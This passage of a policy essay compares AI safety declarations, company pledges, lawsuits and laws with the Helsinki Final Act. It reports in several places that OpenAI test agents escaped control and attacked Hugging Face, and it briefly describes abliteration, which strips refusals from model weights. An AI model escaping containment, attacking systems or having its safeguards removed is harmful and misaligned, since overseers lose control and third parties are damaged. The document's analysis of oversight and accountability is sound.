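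### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, or Paris Call, is the only one of these texts that several governments and companies signed together. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. About fifty people took part, many by video.

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups, and states that the text is open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging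 Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). It omits the civil-society groups and Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, without explanation.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only five of the twenty countries behind the September call (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) are on the Dutch list.

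Even the wording varies between copies. In the Canadian copy, the participants agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list. The word is in the preamble, where it creates no specific duty, but a government that later wants to deny having agreed to verification can cite an official copy that omits the word.

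Five of the declaration's clauses are promises that somebody could in principle catch a signatory breaking.

| Promise | Who made it | What a breach would look like | Weak point in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install mechanisms to shut models down, including in training and internal use | Developers | An employee or evaluator reports that a company has none | Covers only operations within the developer's control |
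| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | All signatories | The repository never appears, or a signatory's findings are not in it | Only "non-sensitive" findings, and no date |
| Offer secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | An employee finds no channel, or suffers for using it | Covers only concerns about "systemic risks" |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Internal papers show that a company knew of a risk and kept quiet | No required level of detail |
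| Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | An authority finds a violation | Nothing to comply with until an authority has acted |

The shutdown promise got most of the press attention. It applies while a company is still training a model or using it internally, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test. However, the developers promised to have a shutdown mechanism without saying when they would use it. The promise is also limited to operations within their control, so it excludes models whose weights (the numbers that make the model work) are free to download. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs have both released such models, and neither can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

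The promise to build a repository is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether it exists. If it does, people can also see which signatories have contributed nothing, and a standard format would make thin reports easier to spot. But each signatory decides for itself which findings are sensitive. The declaration also doesn't assign anyone to build the repository, and shared tasks with no owner or deadline tend to be delayed.

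Of all the clauses in these texts, the whistleblower clause is closest to the words in Principle VII on the rights of individuals. Governments promised that employees and others could raise concerns "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". An engineer in London could cite that sentence to a ministry and ask where to report a concern. The promise probably changes less for France, Finland and the Netherlands, because EU law already requires protected reporting channels for many kinds of wrongdoing. Few of the governments that made the promise are among those that matter most for it. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have their headquarters and most of their researchers in the United States, which did not sign.

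The remaining clauses mostly record attitudes, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken them. Developers "acknowledge" the risk from people who remove safeguards from open models, for instance by abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They also "recognize the importance" of internal testing and of protecting their own researchers. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is liable for large-scale damage.

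The commitments on incident reporting and independent evaluation start out firm and then weaken. The participants want "tangible and immediate results" on incident reporting, among other matters, and describe rapid alert systems as essential. In the details, however, they only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". All the signatories commit to safety standards backed by "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but the developers' own clause commits them to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with existing practices. A company can satisfy that clause by carrying on as before. The drafters at Geneva in 1974 also kept both sides' wording and let each side interpret it in its own way.

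### The dispute over the Paris text

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, responded that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc observes that it contains no shared risk limits. On 24 September, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), CeSIA had already joined two other groups in urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The Paris signatories name growing autonomy and loss of control as risks to evaluate, but they do not say any model is too dangerous to build or any kind of research should stop.

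AI Safety Connect, which published that statement, took a different view of the declaration and is one of the four civil-society signatories on the Canadian list. Both groups had asked for the same limit in September, and the declaration they disagreed about in November does not include it.

Macron argued for the declaration on the grounds that AI is advancing very quickly and nobody can deal with the risks alone. He said afterwards, and Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* also reports, that the participants had backed independent public assessment of the most advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. He wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone. This overstates the agreement, since most of the fifty or so participants represented neither a government nor a company on the list, and Bessent's government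 had declined to sign. The signatories also make a commercial argument. They want a "clear, understandable, and predictable" regulatory framework, and they expect more people to use AI if independent evaluation builds trust in it.

CeSIA's complaint about the lack of enforcement would apply equally to the Final Act, which had no penalties either. The lack of limits is a more serious weakness. A company's published evaluation findings can show that a model is very good at finding holes in computer security, for example, but the declaration doesn't define how good is too good. The companies' 2024 promises were better in this respect, because a company that has set its own threshold has at least given outsiders a standard to judge it by.

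### Promises without a text

The United States and China have made each other some promises about AI since Bletchley, mostly outside shared documents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, each government issued its own statement. Both reported an agreement to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

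The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting seems to have produced no agreed text on AI. The public account is a television interview Bessent gave the next day, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes. Bessent first said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

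These are different promises. A drone that picked and attacked a single target on its own would break the first but probably not the others. A written text would have required the two governments to choose among them. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer promise in November 2024, when, according to the White House, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

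After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain hoped to take international norms on AI to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency. Burnham also wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact is still a proposal, but Britain would be negotiating it with the United States and China, which belong to the G20 but are missing from the Paris Declaration.

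### The AI texts beside the Final Act

Several features of the Final Act later made it useful to people outside government. The table shows which AI texts share them. For the companies' texts, "rivals" means commercial competitors.

| Text | Do rivals sign? | Can individuals invoke it? | What must signatories publish? | Is follow-up scheduled? | Could one recognise a breach? | What each side gains |
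|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final Act, 1975 | Yes, East and West | Yes, Principle VII | The text itself | Yes, Belgrade in 1977 | In some clauses | Moscow: borders and a summit. West: human rights and contacts |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes, US and China | No | Nothing | A further summit | No | China: a seat. West: shared concern about risk |
| Seoul governments, 2024 | No, China absent | No | Nothing | A further summit | Hardly | Cooperation between safety institutes |
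| Seoul companies, 2024 | Yes, including one Chinese firm | No | Safety frameworks | A deadline, the French summit | Yes, for publication | Companies: a say in the rules. Governments: information |
| Paris statement, 2025 | In part, US absent | No | Nothing | Other meetings, no review | No | France: a broad coalition. Poorer states: attention to access |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes, US and China | No | Nothing | A further summit | No | Poorer states: access. AI producers: goodwill and markets |
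| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | No | Nothing | No | Hardly | Smaller powers: a common position |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Yes, six US firms | No | Nothing announced | Overseer promised, no date | In part | Companies: no new law. White House: an answer to public worry |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Companies yes, US and China no | Yes, whistleblowers | Evaluation findings | No | In some clauses | Companies: predictable rules. Governments: information |

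The last column is partly a judgement, since governments rarely announce what they hoped to get. The other columns follow from the texts. The Paris Declaration comes closest to the Final Act in those columns because some individuals can invoke it, it requires publication, and a few of its clauses are specific enough that a signatory could break them.

The AI declarations contain nothing like the review meeting that the Final Act scheduled for Belgrade. Many further meetings have followed the AI summits, but at Bletchley and Seoul governments said only that they looked forward to meeting again, and did not agree to review one another's records. The Paris signatories of 2026 promised a "structured framework for cooperation" but did not say when anyone would meet to build it.

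The Final Act's promise to circulate its text mattered a great deal in the Soviet Union. A similar promise in an AI declaration would add little, because anyone can find the text online within minutes of the signing. Outsiders lack information about the models, and only the Seoul companies and the Paris signatories promised to publish any of it.

The largest difference is in which countries signed which texts. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, which commit them to almost nothing. Neither signed the Paris Declaration, which commits its signatories to rather more. The Soviet Union accepted Principle VII of the Final Act because it got something it wanted in return, but the governments that want firmer AI commitments have not yet offered the United States or China anything comparable.

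## Evidence on whether AI commitments are kept and who uses them

The first AI promises date from 2023, so it is too early to see an effect as delayed as the one claimed for the Final Act. But researchers have already checked whether companies kept some of these promises, and a few politicians, campaigners and state lawyers have begun to hold companies to what they said.

### The promises to the White House

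Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, protect the models' weights from theft, pay people who report security holes, label AI-generated images and audio, and publish what their models can and cannot do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored each company on how well it kept these commitments.

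The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For example, a company got the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the sixteen companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole group settled the rest. They accepted only what a company had published about itself by 31 December 2024.

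| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53 per cent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to the first group's existing practices, which would be a selection effect. (The paper's text lists Adobe at 37 per cent, but its averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50.)

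Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insiders who might steal the weights. The average for rewarding outsiders who report problems was 34 per cent, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated content, but half the companies automatically received full marks because they made no image or audio models. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

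These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company with good defences against theft also has reasons not to describe them. Some scores were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

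The study also has no measurements from before the promises and does not include companies that made none, so it cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. All sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. A high score also did not guarantee safe testing, since OpenAI scored highest but its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face nineteen months after the study's cutoff. None of the study's 30 questions covered whether a company could contain its models during testing.

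### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published the safety frameworks they promised. The eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, ten months after they were due at the Paris summit. Later counts would be harder to interpret, because on 1 January 2026 California began requiring frameworks from the largest developers.

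The deadline seems to have influenced some companies. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, as one would expect if review meetings prompt action. xAI issued a draft that same week and a final version in August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed at Seoul, so those frameworks can't be credited to that summit.

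Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments at home in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance, pledging to assess their models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. The others may have evaluated their models privately. DeepSeek reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or mount cyberattacks, but did not publish the results.

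Companies can change their frameworks after publishing them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, although it said it would announce any such change. Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It described pausing as a collective action problem, in which one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on.

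That commitment closely resembled the strongest promise in the Seoul text. The policy director of METR, a nonprofit that had helped Anthropic write the first such framework in 2023, called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks. The director also worried that without clear thresholds, risk could rise so gradually that nobody would see a reason to stop.

Downs and colleagues would have predicted this, because keeping a promise to pause requires a large sacrifice once dangerous models are close, and no signatory could make the others stop.

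### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known attempt to hold a company to its Seoul promises began after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's limits and safety tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was then Google's most capable model, and the company advertised its lead on standard tests. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later and a fuller account at the end of April.

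Google had promised at Seoul to be open about how it carried out the commitments and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, were involved in assessing its models' risks. PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt development of the most powerful AI, argued that Google had broken this promise by letting the public use a model for weeks before reporting on its safety. In June the group staged a mock trial outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

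On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties made the same accusation in an open letter that PauseAI organised. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online. The group asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that had tested each model.

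Google had earlier said that the March release was "experimental" and that it published model cards when a model became generally available. In reply to the letter, it told *Time* magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, among them Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked its models. This addressed whether anyone had tested the model, but the complaint was mainly about when Google told the public.

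The commitments did not settle the argument, because they set no deadline for reporting on a new model and did not say whether an experimental release counts as deployment. Google's reading was therefore possible but generous, since an "experimental" model can do as much harm as a finished one if as many people can use it.

The Seoul text did not create a body to hear complaints, so nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The British government, which had co-hosted the summit, announced no action against Google. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and named several outside testers, including the AI Security Institute. This was close to what the parliamentarians had asked for. But Google had also signed the EU's code of practice that summer, which requires similar documentation, so the letter may have had little influence.

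The parliamentarians did what the Helsinki monitors in Moscow had done, but with much better access to the press and no risk of arrest. The possible breach was fully public, but Google stood to lose very little from it.

### Employees and watchdogs

In June 2024, two weeks after the Seoul summit, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They doubted that companies would share information about risks voluntarily, so they wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that banned criticism and to let employees raise concerns with regulators and the public. They cited the Bletchley Declaration as evidence that governments recognised the dangers, but it gave them no rights and their demands did not depend on it.

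Watchdogs gained a stronger argument once frameworks had legal force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law. OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group alleged that the company had released it without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act independently for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied. As with Google, the dispute was over the wording of a company's promise, but this time a state official could sue.

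Shareholders have made little visible use of the summit promises, and no court is known to have enforced one.

### From company frameworks to law

Safety frameworks began as an internal company practice. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The AI policy analyst Holden Karnofsky later described them as "if-then commitments", in which a company names a dangerous capability and the protection it will have in place if a model acquires it. Karnofsky argued that people could agree on such commitments without agreeing on how near the danger was, and that voluntary versions could serve as prototypes for regulation. Within two years, legislators in North America and Europe had used them that way.

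| Rule | Status | What developers must do | If a company breaks its own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Signatories write a framework before putting a model on the market | The company can no longer rely on the code to show it obeys the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a framework and follow it | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
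| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Much the same as California | Up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU's AI Act is binding and requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, but it does not say exactly how. A voluntary code of practice provides the details. A company that does not sign the code must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Meta, which had signed the commitments at Seoul, refused to sign the code.

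The code is also more demanding than the Seoul text. Companies must define at least one level of risk beyond what current models have reached, and estimate when their models might pass it. They must report within two days any incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days any serious cybersecurity breach.

SB 53 turns the central Seoul promise into a legal duty, at least for companies that do business in California. It also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. *Regulating the Frontier*, from the American think tank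 AEI, lists Illinois as another state that has enacted a law on frontier models.

However, each company still writes its own framework, and SB 53 lets it weaken that framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can punish a company for violating its current framework but not for replacing it with a weaker one. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and it did not require Anthropic to keep the commitment. The Seoul commitments have no comparable procedure for revision and no penalties.

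Legislators also gave up safety and liability provisions after pressure from the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Companies similarly helped weaken the EU's supply chain rules before the rules applied to anyone.

### When a public promise becomes a legal liability

A company can also become liable for a voluntary promise without any new law. American consumer-protection statutes forbid businesses to deceive their customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national statute, generally has to show that a company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that it mattered to their decisions. Even a claim that the company had no duty to make has to be true.

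In 1998 a campaigner, Marc Kasky, sued the sportswear company Nike under California's unfair competition law over press releases and letters defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the US constitution protected these statements as contributions to a public debate. In 2002 California's highest court ruled that they could count as commercial speech, so Nike could be liable if they were misleading. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, and no court decided whether the statements were true.

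The FTC usually has to place a company under a binding order before it can fine the company for violating that order. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and accepted an order governing its later conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order. The process from public promise to penalty took more than seven years.

Liability depends heavily on how a promise is worded. A court would probably treat "we care about safety" as ordinary advertising, because nobody could prove it false. A statement that a company tests dangerous models only in sealed environments is a factual claim that internal records could contradict. Most clauses in the AI declarations are of the first kind. Only companies' promises can create liability under these consumer deception laws, so a government would not be liable under them for ignoring the Bletchley Declaration.

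California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the law that Kasky used against Nike and on an older rule against public nuisances. The complaint says OpenAI assured the public that it conducted its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". It alleges that OpenAI nevertheless ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped for weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing.

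The suit therefore rests partly on public promises, but they are OpenAI's own statements about its safeguards. The complaint's opening paragraphs, which set out the case, do not mention the Seoul commitments or the promises to the White House. Its title page does not cite SB 53, although that law was in force when the attack happened. A win on the nuisance claim alone would not depend on any promise, since Bonta could argue that releasing uncontrolled agents onto the internet endangers the public whatever OpenAI had said.

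Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This reply might persuade a court that the problem is difficult, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of misleading the public, because a company that knows a problem is unsolved has more reason not to claim to have it under control.

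Florida had sued OpenAI in June. EPIC, an American privacy group, reports that the state wants to stop the company from "continuing to misrepresent ChatGPT as safe". That case also concerns the company's statements to its customers rather than to governments at a summit.

The FTC's inquiry is harder to assess because the agency has published little about it. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News also covered them in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), Curi's source said each demand was more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency also asked for marketing materials, which investigators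 would want if they planned to compare the companies' claims with their conduct. Nothing public indicates that the FTC is relying on the Seoul or White House commitments, though it could cite them as examples of such claims.

Consumer law punishes companies that break specific promises but not those that promise nothing, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to sign vague declarations and publish as little as possible. SB 53 partly corrects this incentive by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

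### Whether the laws needed the summits

Judging by the order of events, the idea of regulating AI owes little to the summits. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Bletchley. The rules on general-purpose models came later, but legislators were already debating them when ChatGPT alarmed the public in late 2022. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have required developers to write safety protocols and follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year.

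The summits more plausibly influenced the form of the laws. Only three companies had frameworks before Seoul, and twelve had them by the end of 2025. In the opening findings of SB 53, the California legislature notes that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. Legislators could present the bill as a way to make every large developer do what the better ones already did. Anthropic endorsed it partly for that reason. A company also has a harder time calling a rule unworkable when it has already publicly promised to follow something similar.

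Without the summits, California would probably still have passed some law on frontier models, since Wiener had started working on one before the Seoul summit and Anthropic's framework was already available to copy. But fewer companies would have had frameworks, and more could have argued that the requirement was untested. The summits probably made this kind of law easier to pass, though nobody can say by how much.

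Critics of voluntary pledges think they hinder regulation. After the first White House commitments, the linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that officials should not be bargaining with companies: "The government should act in the public interest and regulate." A government that has just announced an agreement can claim to have acted, and companies can ask for time to show that it works.

Some direct evidence supports this. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to accept a voluntary signature in place of a legal duty, by treating developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In 2023 companies said they would keep their White House promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a comprehensive law, although OpenAI and Anthropic both support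 a pending bill. Duball interpreted the White House accord of September 2026 as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

Critics can also cite Britain, which hosted the first summit and whose government, elected in 2024, promised binding rules for the most powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) noted that the government had not yet introduced them, and at the end of 2026 Britain still had no such law. But the paper's history of British policy also suggests that the pledges were not the main reason. British governments had preferred light regulation since at least 2018, when a parliamentary committee recommended a voluntary code, and after leaving the EU they promoted this as a commercial advantage. A government that dislikes regulation will tend to choose pledges and avoid legislation, so a country can have pledges and no law without either causing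 the other.

The EU, California and New York all legislated while voluntary commitments were in place, so pledges do not always prevent laws. Pledges may delay legislation more where the same government negotiates them and would have to propose the law, as in Washington and London. The California legislature had not negotiated any of the pledges, so it had no agreement of its own to protect.

Some analysts who accept voluntary standards as a start want governments to enforce them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the September accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American-led standards body. Brookings, another think tank, called the proposal "obviously self-serving" but recommended that the G7 governments accept it and make the standards enforceable.

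Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI wanted tougher amendments to a law it had opposed a year earlier. None of its promises had changed since then, but its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Bonta's office would soon announce that it was investigating.

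## Whether the analogy between Helsinki and the AI declarations holds

The Final Act became useful because some people badly wanted to use it and some governments had something they could withhold. An AI declaration could work the same way only if similar people and governments supported it.

Writers on AI have hardly discussed the comparison with Helsinki, and most look to arms control instead. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, suggests that norms like those behind the nuclear taboo could stigmatise unethical AI practices. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, rejects the Cold War hotline as a model because nuclear arsenals, unlike most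 AI risk, belong to a few states with chains of command. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, comes closest to the critics of 1975 in dismissing the AI summits as "pageantry", but does not mention the Final Act.

Nobody prominent seems to have argued in print that the AI declarations will work as the Final Act did, or that they cannot. The premises below and most of the objections are therefore reconstructions. Even a close parallel would not prove that the declarations will work. The commentary to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), makes the general point that a precedent shows a mechanism is feasible but does not show that it will be effective.

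### Six premises

The argument is that AI promises could change conduct years later, as the Final Act arguably did, because:

1. The parties that matter have signed.
2. People within their reach want to use the text.
3. Outsiders can see breaches.
4. Someone with leverage cares about them.
5. Regular reviews keep the matter open.
6. There is time for a slow effect.

The United States and China have signed only the least demanding international texts on AI, which weakens the analogy with Helsinki. In the analogy's favor, companies are also parties, and most leading American developers made specific promises at Seoul. But the signatories of 1975 had already decided to reduce tensions. In the Centre for European Reform's *Can this Cold War agreement broker peace between Russia and the West?*, the analyst Ian Bond describes Helsinki as a guide for "parties already committed to de-escalation".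 Bond is writing about Russia, but the AI competitors have not decided to slow down either. When Trump agreed to an AI alert channel with Xi in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Soviet citizens used Principle VII to claim rights of their own. A Baptist whose children the state had taken away knew what the government had promised and what it had done. Few people have such a personal stake in whether a company tests a model for biological risks, and most of the people such tests might protect have never heard of the promise to run them. However, the Moscow group began with only eleven people, and sixty British parliamentarians have already invoked the Seoul commitments against Google.

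Breaches of the AI declarations may be harder for outsiders to see than breaches of the Final Act. A prisoner's family notices an arrest, but a training run takes place inside a data centre. Outsiders can photograph the building and estimate its electricity use without learning what the model can do or which systems its agents have accessed. According to California's complaint, OpenAI itself learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. A monitoring group is unlikely to catch a breach that the developer has missed.

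Governments may see more of what AI companies do than the public does. In August 2026 leading American companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets federal officials review frontier models. But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework, so the public cannot check which models it covers or which thresholds apply. The Soviet government, by contrast, printed the Final Act in its newspapers. The best reply is that several of the AI promises are promises to publish something, which anyone can check.

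In the 1970s the American government cared about Soviet dissidents, at least some of the time, and could offer Moscow trade and arms agreements. It has much more power over AI companies than it had over Moscow, but apparently little wish to use it. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the White House accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. According to Beckedahl's *KI-Weltuntergang wird durch moralisch-bindende Selbstregulierung verhindert* (2026), the companies will set the standards at regular meetings among themselves. But other authorities matter too. California's attorney general did not need Washington's permission to sue OpenAI, and the European Union can fine American developers that sell in Europe.

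No AI declaration schedules a meeting at which signatories review one another's records. The United Nations might provide a substitute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel released a preliminary report (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). But the panel assesses the technology, not whether particular governments or companies have kept their commitments. To provide that kind of review, delegates would have to start citing individual cases, as the Americans did at Belgrade.

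Even a summit without a formal review can put pressure on companies. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit of February 2025 that OpenAI had just reported on its progress, Google DeepMind had updated its framework, and the Emirati company G42 had published one.

Time may be the biggest problem with the analogy. The Berlin Wall opened fourteen years after the Final Act, and fourteen years after Bletchley will be 2037. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face 32 months after Bletchley. In April 1978, 32 months after the Final Act, Orlov was in prison awaiting trial.

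Legislators and diplomats also work slowly. The EU took three years to adopt its AI Act. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites the hurried effort to fit generative AI into the act as a sign that an accelerating technology is hard to regulate. The EU has since postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A UN expert called for a moratorium on robotic weapons in 2013, and governments still have no treaty on them.

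Communist rule in Eastern Europe took fourteen years to collapse after the Final Act, but mobilisation began after nine months, when Soviet dissidents formed the first monitoring group. An accident can also make the consequences of breaking a promise more serious, and do so faster than the Helsinki monitors did. Within about four months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had asked for a tougher law, leaders of twenty countries had called for mandatory testing, and California had sued.

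Not everyone reacted that way. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety* that in September Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development and said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the concerns. Relying on accidents is also risky, because a bad enough one would do the harm that the promises were meant to prevent.

### What restraint costs against a rival

Keeping an AI commitment can help a rival, which may be the largest difference from Helsinki, though none of the six premises covers it. The Final Act's human-rights promises concerned how a state treated its own citizens. When Moscow freed a prisoner, the United States gained no military advantage. But a developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor, and a government that requires the delay may fear losing ground to a rival state. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it dropped its commitment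 to pause.

Under the earlier inequality, a company breaks its promise when its gain, G, is greater than the expected loss, p × L. Suppose breaking the promise is worth 3 if the rival shows restraint and 15 if it does not, because a company that holds back alone falls behind. If q is the chance that the rival shows restraint, then G = 3 + 12(1 − q). With an expected loss of 8, the company keeps its promise only if q is above about 58 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the argument in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. A declaration that nobody verifies does little to raise q. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust.

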